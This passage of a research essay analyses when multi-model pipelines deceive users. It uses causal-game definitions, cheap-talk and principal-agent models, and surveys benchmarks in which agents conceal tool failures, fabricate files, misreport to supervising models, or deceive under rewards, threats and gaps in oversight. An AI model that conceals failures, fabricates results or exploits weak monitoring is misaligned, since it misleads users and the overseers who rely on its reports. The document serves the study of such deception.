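The right side is the average utility of the alternative when Y takes the value it would have had under π, in the set of situations W. Both Y and W must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome it has no influence on. They also prove that intention requires the same directed path in the diagram as an instrumental control incentive. Their results cover one agent with one decision, so applying them to a merged agent with two decisions goes beyond what they proved.

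Sahbane and colleagues illustrate all three clauses with a war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. An opponent sees only that move and wants to attack a weak signaler. The signaler gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaler always defends and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. Always defending earns the signaler 2.9 on average. Retreating when weak would lower that to 2.8, but would raise it to 3.0 if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaler therefore defends when weak with the intention of preventing an attack, and in doing so deceives the opponent about its strength.

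### The always-recommend policy, clause by clause

The product-advice pipeline plays nearly the same game. Modeled as a merged agent, it earns 1 per sale and recommends every product to users who buy only what it recommends. Let φ be "the product works", and suppose the product fails.

The user satisfies the second clause. They buy, as they would if they had seen the product work, and they would not buy if they had seen it fail. They therefore believe that the product works, and they are wrong. Belief in this sense does not require conviction, since a user who knows that the pipeline recommends everything puts the chance that the product works at 0.6 and still buys. Under the definition this user is deceived, which may seem odd, but so is the opponent in the war game, who also knows the signaler's policy.

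To check the first clause, we compare the pipeline's policy with honest recommendations. Recommending everything earns 1.0, and honest recommendations earn 0.6. If users were certain to buy the failing products too, honest recommendations would also earn 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the pipeline intends the sale of failing products. In the equilibrium where users buy regardless of the answer, the pipeline can't affect the sale, so it intends nothing and deceives nobody, even though its answers and the users' losses are the same.

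The third clause holds because the pipeline recommends the product whether or not it works. Its behavior doesn't respond to φ, so it doesn't believe φ. A stricter clause, requiring the deceiver to believe that φ is false, would not count the signaler in the war game as a deceiver, since a signaler that always defends shows no belief about its own strength. A system could then avoid ever counting as a deceiver by ignoring the facts completely, which is a reason to keep the weaker clause.

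A developer can test whether a language model intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message from a user who feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. The developer could test the writer in the same way by adding to the note that the user has already bought the product. If the writer then stops recommending doubtful products, it was probably recommending them to make the sale.

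The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the new sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm.

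### Which part deceives?

Applying the definition to single parts requires two more scorings besides JOINT, which rewards both parts for each sale, and SPLIT, which rewards the writer for each sale and the searcher for short notes.

- **SPLIT with a penalty** is like SPLIT, except that the writer loses 2 for recommending a product that anything in its prompt reports as failing.
- **FILTER** replaces the searcher with fixed code. The code copies the search result into the note, but an engineer has added a filter that deletes bad findings. The writer's score is for faithfulness to the note: it earns 1 for warning if the note reports a failure, and 1 for recommending if it doesn't.

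Under all four scorings, the pipeline recommends every product and the user buys it, so the second clause holds whenever the product fails. The table covers the other two clauses and, for JOINT, assumes that the writer ignores the note.

| Scoring | Who | Intends the sale? | Lacks the belief that the product works? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOINT | searcher | no | yes | no intention |
| JOINT | writer | yes | yes | deceives |
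| JOINT | merged agent | yes | yes | deceives |
| SPLIT | searcher | no | yes | no intention |
| SPLIT | writer | yes | yes | deceives |
| SPLIT | merged agent | yes | yes | deceives |
| SPLIT with a penalty | searcher | no | yes | no intention |
| SPLIT with a penalty | writer | yes | no | no disbelief |
| SPLIT with a penalty | merged agent | yes | unclear | unclear |
| FILTER | filter | – | – | no agent |
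| FILTER | writer | no | no | no intention |
| FILTER | merged agent | – | – | no agent that pursues sales |

Under JOINT and plain SPLIT, merging makes no difference, because the writer already deceives the user by itself. The writer never sees the search result, but it would recommend the product even if it did. The searcher fails the first clause in both cases, under JOINT because its note doesn't affect sales, and under SPLIT because sales don't affect its payoff.

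The penalty changes what the writer believes. If its prompt reported a failure, recommending would earn 1 − 2 = −1 and warning would earn 0, so it would warn. Since it recommends after a short note and would warn after a bad report, it believes that the product works, and its mistake is sincere. The searcher has seen the product fail, but it leaves this out only to keep the note short. One part has the intention and the other lacks the belief, so neither satisfies all three clauses. (If the searcher earned its reward from sales, it would leave the failure out to save the sale, and it would then deceive the user itself.)

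Under FILTER, the writer's score doesn't depend on the sale, so the writer can't intend the sale. The filter fails the adaptation test for agents because it would keep deleting bad findings whatever effect this had. The combined system responds to the faithfulness score but not to sales. If the developer also freezes the writer, Proposition 16 of Jørgensen and colleagues rules out even that agency, provided its other conditions hold.

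### What does the merged agent believe?

SPLIT with a penalty leaves one hard case. A merged agent saw the product fail when it wrote the note, then recommended the product without access to that information. There are at least three ways to decide what it believed.

A modeler could base the merged agent's beliefs on the decision that produces the user's answer. The agent then believes what the writer believes, namely that the product works, so it doesn't deceive anyone. This fits how we treat people who have honestly forgotten something, but it also lets developers make any pipeline count as sincere by putting a lossy step between the search and the answer.

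Alternatively, everything that any part has received could count. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in language-model agents, takes roughly this view. It defines deception as goal-directed behavior that misrepresents the actual situation, and requires that what the agent expresses differ from either the information available to it or the state of its environment. In its example, an agent claims that a download succeeded although the tool reported that the file doesn't exist. If "available" includes the search result that the searcher saw, the merged agent deceives. But a large pipeline may receive thousands of documents, and on this view it would disbelieve its answer whenever one of them contradicted that answer, even if no later step used the document.

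The third approach is to ask why the finding disappeared. The earlier observation counts against the merged agent if the pipeline lost the finding because losing it served the sale, but not if the finding disappeared for some other reason. This seems the best of the three approaches because it treats dropping a finding as one more thing that an agent can do for a reason. The drawback is that the modeler has to know how the parts came to behave as they do, as well as what the pipeline does with a single request.

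Under SPLIT with a penalty, the searcher is brief because it is rewarded for brevity. If a developer rewarded correct answers but left the searcher's payoff unchanged, the notes would still be short, so the finding was not left out to increase sales. The earlier test for merging supports this conclusion. The merged agent responds differently to the accuracy reward than the separate parts do, so it is the wrong model of them, and a verdict of deception based on it would also be wrong.

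We can add an automatic tuning process that tries two searchers, one trained for brevity and one trained for full reports, and keeps whichever makes the pipeline sell more. With full reports, the penalized writer warns against failing products and 60% of users buy. With short notes, all users buy, so the process keeps the searcher trained for brevity. If the developer instead scores the process on correct answers, it keeps the searcher trained for full reports, because the pipeline is then right every time, compared with 60% of the time with short notes. So when the reward changes in the way that exposed the difference between the models, the pipeline and its tuning process together respond as a merged agent would.

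This larger system satisfies all three clauses when the product fails. It intends the sale, the user has a false belief, and the finding disappeared because it would have lost the sale. The searcher still aims only for short notes, and the writer still believes its own answer. So a pipeline can deceive its user when none of its model calls does, but the deceiver then includes the process that chose the parts.

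A developer who checks each model call separately would miss this kind of deception. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a procedure that tests the three clauses in every possible situation. They used it as a "shield" during training, replacing deceptive policies with honest ones. In their two small games, it removed the deception and kept the best honest policy. But the searcher and the writer would both pass if the procedure were applied to each separately. Their other method removes the link between the signaler's move and the target's decision during training. It worked in the war game, but it left the agent with nothing to learn in a game where influencing the target was the only way to get any reward. A writer rewarded only for sales would have the same problem.

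*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects and doesn't require intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to hold a belief at odds with the signaler's own, and this changes the receiver's behavior to the signaler's benefit. A pipeline could meet this definition, but the modeler still has to say what the signaler believes. If the signaler is the writer under FILTER, its belief matches the user's and there is no deception, but there may be if the signaler is the whole pipeline, including the search tool.

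### Three checkers and a vote

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a group can believe something that its members don't. Voting gives one reason to think it can. Suppose the pipeline has three checkers, and a product suits the user only if its battery lasts all day and it fits their phone. Each checker judges both conditions and draws the conclusion that follows from its own judgments.

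| | Battery lasts | Fits the phone | Suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Checker 2 | yes | no | no |
| Checker 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each checker's answers are consistent. The pipeline recommends the product if the orchestrator takes a vote on each question and works out the conclusion itself, but warns against it if the orchestrator takes a vote on the conclusion. This is the discursive dilemma, which started as a puzzle about courts with several judges. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. When the questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members and treats all members alike and all questions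 alike.

A modeler therefore can't find out what the pipeline believes just by polling its parts, because the result depends on which question they are asked. If there are three requirements instead of two, and each checker doubts a different one, every requirement still passes by two votes to one. The orchestrator then recommends a product that all three checkers consider unsuitable.

This recommendation conflicts with what every checker believes, but that alone doesn't make it deceptive. The checkers reported honestly, and the vote-counting code is not an agent. The intention clause fails unless someone chose the voting method for its effect on the user. A developer who tried both methods and kept the one that produced more sales would be in the same position as the tuning process that kept the brief searcher.

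### Lies that no member tells

A company can apparently lie even though no individual in it does. Suppose the directors know that a product is dangerous but have a spokesperson announce that it is safe. The spokesperson believes the announcement, and the directors say nothing in public. The directors are like the searcher, which has the search result, and the spokesperson is like the writer, which gives the answer.

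The explanation of this case depends on what it means for a group to believe something. On one popular account, a group believes what its members jointly accept, whether or not they believe it themselves. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* gives the example of a jury that accepts only admissible evidence and so believes that a defendant is innocent, although no juror believes it. Oxford University Press's blog describes a hiring committee that says a candidate is the most qualified, defends this to administrators and recruits her heavily. The committee's actions show that it thinks she is the best candidate, even if each member would privately deny it. Judging the committee's belief by its actions is close to the behavioral notion of belief in causal games.

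Jennifer Lackey objects in *Group Belief* that this account turns group lies into sincere statements. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all know that smoking causes cancer but formally vote to accept that it is safe. If joint acceptance is belief, the company believes what it tells its customers, so it isn't lying. The same objection applies to a developer who declares the filtered note the pipeline's official record. A jury differs because everyone in court knows that juries must ignore some evidence, whereas the pipeline's user doesn't know that a filter exists. Schwengerer (2022) replies in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that Lackey's argument is not decisive.

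A simpler view, which Lackey (2018) describes as the deflationary approach, is that a group's states and acts are just its members' states and acts, "summed up". This view fits the company case well, because the directors' disbelief counts as the company's. But it still needs a criterion for which members count. The directors count because they decided what the spokesperson would say, and why. The searcher under SPLIT also determines what material the writer has, but not in order to make the sale. A searcher that hides failures from a cautious writer in order to make sales is much more like the directors, and it already deceives the user by itself.

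### Safe parts and unsafe systems

As with deception, a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, where an agent is called unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a program from some dangerous class. In their construction, one agent only sends a number k to a second agent, which runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own secret number. Each agent is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe exactly when k equals that secret number.

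It follows that no list of approved agents can be drawn up so that a pair is safe if and only if both agents are on it. Take two senders and two receivers, with secret numbers 1 and 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. Sender 1 should then be safe with receiver 1, but that pair is unsafe.

The same argument applies to correct answers in the product-advice pipeline. Suppose one searcher reports only products that work, and its writer takes silence to mean that the product fails. Another searcher reports only products that fail, and its writer takes silence to mean that the product works. Both pairs are always right, so an exact list would have to include all four parts. But if the developer combines the first searcher with the second writer, the pipeline recommends every product.

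Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can each run a harmless program, yet the two programs run in sequence can do the same thing as a dangerous one. A monitor that sees only one agent would see only a harmless program. As some evidence that this matters in practice, they cite experiments by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models.

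The analogy with honesty is limited because running a dangerous program is a matter of behavior, while deception also depends on intent. Franco and Gershenson note that a system viewed as a whole is a bigger agent, to which their results for single agents apply. A monitor that read every context window in the mismatched pipeline could likewise see that the search result contradicts the recommendation, but that would establish only that the answer is false. If the developer trained all four parts for accuracy and then combined the wrong two, no part aims at the sale and nobody meant to mislead the user.

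### When merging turns an accident into a lie

A modeler with only the logs of the FILTER pipeline might draw it as one agent that sees the search result and earns 1 per sale. In this drawing, all three clauses hold whenever the product fails. But the pipeline does not have the goal of making sales. If users started buying only what it warned them against, an agent with that goal would switch to warnings, while this pipeline would keep recommending everything and sell nothing.

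*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same error. One coin flip determines whether a system says it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system says it will trade and conceal the fact. The system looks deceitful if we judge it by that outcome alone, although nothing in it selects concealment for its effect. A language model also samples its words at random, so one false answer in a log may be an unlikely draw from a model that gave the true answer a higher probability.

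The reason for a deception can also lie outside the system that carries it out. Shkolnikov compares a language model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Under FILTER, the writer is like that person, so we have to ask why the engineer added the filter. Starace and colleagues judge intent by asking whether the system was designed to cause the outcome. They don't count errors and bugs as deception, but they hold that developers who don't understand what their system does are still responsible for it. An engineer whose length limit happens to cut off bad findings has therefore not deceived anyone, but may still be to blame for the users' losses.

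Shkolnikov suggests telling the cases apart by checking whether the falsehood appears only where it brings an advantage. A trader who denies an insider trade keeps the profits, while one who falsely confesses to a trade gains nothing, so a model that favors only the denial is probably responding to the advantage. To test the filter, the developer could look at requests about a competitor's products, where bad findings would help sales. A bug would delete those findings too, but a filter that someone maintains to help sales would probably leave them in. The answer can also change over time. If the engineer discovers that a bug is deleting bad findings and keeps it because sales are good, the pipeline behaves as before, but the sale is now the reason the filter is there.

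## Is it deception when one part of a pipeline misleads another?

A searcher can mislead the writer as well as the user, for example by reporting the result of a search it never ran. If a modeler treats the two calls as one agent, that agent is sending the report to itself, so the report has no other recipient to deceive. If the modeler treats them as separate players, the report is a move in a signaling game, in which an informed player sends a message and another player acts on it.

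The merged model represents the pipeline's output to the user and the utility of that output. Because it has only one utility, it can't represent a searcher whose utility rises when the writer makes mistakes. A model that treats each call as a separate agent can, but the modeler has to assign a utility to every call, and a badly chosen one introduces a conflict between calls that training didn't create.

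Some accounts allow an agent to deceive itself. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) allows for dishonesty toward oneself, and Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, treats self-deception as a game between a sender and the sender's future self. The motive for self-deception arises when the two selves want different things, which cannot happen in a merged agent with one utility. Such an agent can still gain from forgetting if its payoff depends on what the note says, as it does under SPLIT with a penalty.

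### How much a biased searcher gives away

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, where the two want different actions. Economists call this cheap talk if the messages don't directly affect either party's payoff and the receiver can't check them.

Suppose the search tool now returns a quality score ω, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the writer gives the user a rating a. The writer's loss is (a − ω)², which is smallest when the rating equals the score. The searcher's loss is (a − ω − b)², which is smallest when the rating is higher than the score by b, the searcher's bias.

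A subagent can have a bias without any hidden agenda. Suppose the developer rewards the searcher for an accurate final rating and adds a bonus of 0.2 times the rating, because high ratings sell products. The searcher's payoff is then

$$-(a-\omega)^2+0.2\,a\;=\;-(a-\omega-0.1)^2+0.2\,\omega+0.01$$

The last two terms don't depend on the rating, so the searcher behaves exactly as if it had a bias of 0.1.

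Exact reports are not an equilibrium. If the writer took every number at face value, the searcher would add 0.1. If the writer subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the searcher would add 0.2, and so on. Vaguer messages can be stable. Let the searcher write "low" for scores below a cut t and "high" for scores above it. The writer's best rating is the average score in each range, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A searcher whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between the messages, so the rating it wants, t + b, lies halfway between those two:

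$$t+b=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac t2+\tfrac{1+t}2\Big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\tfrac12-2b$$

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the ratings are 0.15 and 0.65. A searcher that sees 0.3 does best with a rating of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message is not possible. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive x. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, so the message gives the writer no information.

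Scores within a range of length ℓ have a variance of ℓ²/12, and the score falls in that range with probability ℓ. The writer's mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx0.031$$

With no message, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. The table compares these results with those of a merged agent and a naive writer, scoring each with both parts' original loss functions.

| Case | Writer's average loss | Searcher's average loss |
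|---|---|---|
| Merged agent with the writer's payoff | 0 | 0.010 |
| Merged agent with the sum of both payoffs | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Separate players, two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Separate players, no useful message | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Writer that takes an exaggerated score at face value | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Either merger would leave both parts better off than the two-message equilibrium. The searcher would benefit from committing to exact reports, which would cut its loss from 0.041 to 0.010, but once it sees a score it has an incentive to exaggerate. A modeler who merges the parts assumes that this incentive doesn't exist.

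The writer can correct for a frozen searcher's bias, however. If the searcher always adds 0.1 to its ratings, the writer can subtract 0.1 and get every rating right. A bias does lasting damage only if the searcher's rule adapts to the writer's corrections.

### Losing information without being deceived

The writer in the two-message equilibrium is poorly informed but not necessarily deceived. Sobel calls a message deceptive if another message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, in a sense he defines precisely. By this standard, every equilibrium outcome of Crawford and Sobel's model can arise without deception. The two-message outcome also involves no lies if "low" simply means "below 0.3", because the searcher's message is then true, though incomplete.

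The behavioral definition used for causal games, which requires the target to act on a false belief, leads to the same answer. The writer chooses 0.15 after reading "low" because that is the average score it expects. If learning that some uncertain claim is true left this average unchanged, learning that it is false would also leave it unchanged. So the writer doesn't count as believing any uncertain claim. It believes only what the message makes certain, such as that the score is below 0.3, and this is true.

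The searcher deceives the naive writer in the table's last row. When the score is 0.5, the searcher reports 0.6 to raise the rating, and the writer believes it. Yet this writer's loss is 0.009, less than a third of the loss of the writer that is not deceived. A developer who compared the pipelines only by counting false notes would therefore prefer the one with the worse ratings.

### What language models do when told they have a bias

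Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in this game, over almost 40,000 calls. Each model saw the score, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a message. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned to infer the score from the messages.

The models typically announced the score plus their bias rather than using vague language. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the models' messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (revealing nothing about the score) to 1 (revealing it completely), while the most informative equilibrium allows 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their payoffs made almost no difference.

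Some of the models could describe the equilibrium when told how many ranges it has. The four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. But using the ranges usually raised the sender's own loss, because the sender can't further influence a receiver that has already learned to subtract the bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vagueness lowered the sender's loss.

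Nobody trained the models on the game's payoffs either, so the results apply better to a frozen searcher with a biased prompt than to one trained on a biased reward. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement and tended to send less informative messages as the bias grew.

### The case for treating subagents like employees

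Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that an orchestrator and its subagents resemble an employer and its staff. Economists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who does the work the agent. The principal faces two difficulties:

- **Hidden information**, or adverse selection: the agent knows something about itself before the principal hires it. A seller of used cars knows which ones are defective.
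- **Hidden action**, or moral hazard: the principal can't see what the agent does after being hired. An employee on a fixed wage may put in little effort.

Rauba and colleagues argue that subagents receive prompts, tool results and reasoning that the orchestrator doesn't automatically see, and that showing it everything would be inefficient. An orchestrator that is itself a language model has a limited context window, tends to lose information in long inputs, and would defeat the purpose of delegating if it read all the work. So some information relevant to the task stays with the subagents. If their goals also differ from the orchestrator's, they may have reason to withhold or distort that information. Rauba and colleagues call the resulting shortfall agency loss, and they regard scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, as an instance of it.

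They recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. The designer can restrict what outcomes are possible or change what each outcome pays. For the product-advice pipeline, suppose the searcher can skip the search and guess, which saves it a cost of 0.1. Answers are always correct if it searches and correct 60% of the time if it doesn't. A fixed reward gives it no reason to search. With a bonus w for a correct answer, it searches if

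$$w-0.1\;\ge\;0.6\,w,\qquad\text{that is, if } w\ge0.25$$

The developer doesn't have to watch the searcher at all. For hidden information, Rauba and colleagues suggest ways to get agents to reveal their type, along with reputation scores, internal prediction markets, tournaments, and audits that start when something looks abnormal. These are research proposals, and the paper doesn't test any of them on a pipeline.

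Two parts of the case are weaker than the analogy suggests. First, most of the evidence that models have conflicting goals comes from experiments in which a single model faced humans, and some of those experiments included a threat to replace the model. Rauba and colleagues describe scheming between models as a possible future case. Second, a bonus works only on a part that responds to it. Rauba and colleagues answer doubts about rationality by pointing out that developers train language models to optimize objectives, but a frozen searcher will not start searching because someone has changed its payoff. If the parts are frozen, the developer can only choose better ones, audit them, and restrict what they can send.

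Restricting messages may be the easiest of these to implement in a small pipeline. The orchestrator could refuse any note that doesn't include the tool's raw output. This turns cheap talk into what Sobel calls a disclosure game, where the sender can withhold information but can't make false claims. The searcher may still be able to hide results by staying silent if the writer doesn't know whether the search found anything.

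### When the parts share a reward

Rauba and colleagues concede that hidden information is harmless if incentives are fully aligned and reports are truthful. This covers pipelines whose developers train all the parts on one reward, provided nothing else makes their incentives differ. In the rating example, a shared reward for accuracy sets the bias to zero, and exact reports become an equilibrium. Auditing such a searcher for disloyalty would be pointless, since misleading the writer would not increase its reward.

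The writer may remain uninformed even with zero bias, because cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages. The error in that equilibrium is 0.083. This is a failure to coordinate, and changing the incentives doesn't address it.

Shared rewards can also produce notes that are false when read as plain English but mislead no part of the pipeline. Suppose the searcher and the writer settle on a code in which "works" means that the product fails and "fails" means that it works. The final answers are all correct. In Sobel's terms the notes are lies, because they contradict the accepted meaning of the words, but they don't deceive the writer. They would deceive a human monitor or a replacement writer.

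Agreement among the parts doesn't protect the user either. Under JOINT scoring with a reward for sales, the searcher and the writer have no conflicting incentives, but the pipeline still recommends products that fail. To reveal this problem, a principal-agent analysis would have to treat the user, rather than the orchestrator, as the principal.

### How often agents misreport to users

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks of five types, set in eight scenarios such as medicine and education. In every task, something prevented the agent from doing what the user asked, and nobody encouraged it to lie. GPT-5 judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent concealed it, averaged over 11 models.

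| Obstacle | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5% | Kimi-k2, 97.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B, 55.0% | Kimi-k2, 90.0% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B, 2.5% | GLM-4.5, 90.0% |
| No tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 30.0% | Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, 97.5% |
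| File to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | GPT-5, 0% | DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, 82.5% |

In the third row, the agent also had to give an answer that matched the wrong file. In the last row, agents fabricated the file and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 often wrote such a file too, but said its contents were synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest.

They tried several changes on three of the more deceptive models:

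| Change | DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | Kimi-k2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Drop the task that follows the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

Guo and colleagues call the effect of the explicit instruction limited, though two of the three rates fell by more than half.

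Every report in this benchmark went to a user. The causes may well carry over to reports between models, because orchestrators commonly require a fixed output format and chain tasks together. For example, a searcher that has to answer "works" or "fails" can't report that its tool broke. The word "deception" carries over less well, because the benchmark counts any report that looks like success after a failed run, whatever the agent intended. Guo and colleagues think this can happen without any aim to deceive.

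*DecepEval* tests what makes newer models more likely to deceive, using 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional domains. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds a threat, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflicting demand. The language model Claude Fable 5 judged the runs and agreed with human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table shows deception rates without and with the added inducement.

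| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% → 78.4% | 7.2% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% → 66.6% | 13.2% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
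| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

In the tool-use tasks, rewards raised deception the most for eight of the nine models. Claude Opus 5 deceived less often with all four inducements (19.3% of cases) than with one (58.7%). The drop came mainly from more refusals, perhaps because the manipulation had become obvious.

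The main experiments vary the temptations and don't test remedies, but one comparison suggests that verification may help. The induced rate was 37.2% in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim, and above 70% in medicine, law and finance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a sharper contrast on another benchmark. Agents falsely claimed success at a rate of 3% where an independent process could verify their actions, and 44–52% where it couldn't.

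DecepEval's agents report to people and organizations described in their instructions, and no second model acts on what they write. Its warning that honesty under one prompt is weak evidence of honesty under another still applies to a pipeline's searcher. An orchestrator that adds "the user is waiting, and only complete reports count" to the searcher's prompt changes the conditions under which the searcher's honesty was tested.

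### Reports from one model to another

A few studies have directly tested for deception between models in a pipeline. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *LH-Deception* (2025), one language model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup and reported to another model, which gave feedback and decided whether each task was complete. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding, added pressure. A third model then read the whole history and flagged deception.

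The share of interactions flagged as deceptive ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324, with GPT-4o at 63.7%. Most of the deception was fabrication. The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less, but its warnings often had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly failed to cite sources in the required form, even after claiming to have "internalized" the requirement. Judging each step with the whole history in view found 7.1% more cases than judging it right after the event, so an orchestrator that checks notes one at a time will miss some.

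*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put six families of models into games with a hierarchy and added wages, oversight or elections one at a time. Most models, including reliably honest ones, shifted toward making deals when they earned a salary or toward deception when they were anonymous. This result fits the principal-agent view better than the cheap-talk experiment does, because here the models responded to incentives they had only been told about.

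The receiving model can also distort an honest report. In more than 12,000 runs with eight models, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*) changed the material that subordinates passed to a senior agent. Senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings, but they followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions and dropped witnesses' stated limitations from up to 65% of the claims they cited. In the product-advice pipeline, a searcher could write "works, according to one unreliable review", and the writer might pass on only "works".

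These experiments used models as released and didn't train the two sides together on one reward, so they can't show whether joint training would remove the misreporting.

### When a false note matters in the merged model

If the searcher and the writer are modeled as one agent, a false note between them no longer misleads a separate agent, but it can still mislead the user. Suppose the search tool breaks, the searcher writes "works" because the format requires an answer, and the writer tells the user that the pipeline checked the product and found that it works. In the merged model, one agent has made a false claim to the user. Whether it deceived the user depends on why the note was false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgment, and a pipeline can do the same. If the searcher writes "works" after every tool failure,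 even when the developer rewards warnings instead of sales, the false note comes from a habit rather than the incentive to sell.

A false note can also be evidence against modeling the searcher and writer as one agent. An agent that wants accurate ratings has no reason to mislead itself, so a searcher that makes the ratings less accurate by misleading the writer is not acting as part of such an agent. The developer can measure the lost accuracy by putting the raw search result into the writer's prompt. If the single-agent model is right and a note can carry the whole result, the ratings should not improve. In the cheap-talk example, however, this change would reduce the error from 0.031 to 0.

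An improvement in ratings doesn't show why the notes were bad, because a searcher may also garble results it is trying to report accurately. To find the cause, the developer can remove the searcher's bonus for high ratings and retrain it. If its notes become precise, the searcher and writer had conflicting payoffs, and the modeler should have kept them separate. If the notes stay bad, the searcher is probably unable to do better or is stuck in a poor convention. If the raw result never improved the ratings, the notes may have been good enough, or the writer may be ignoring what it reads.
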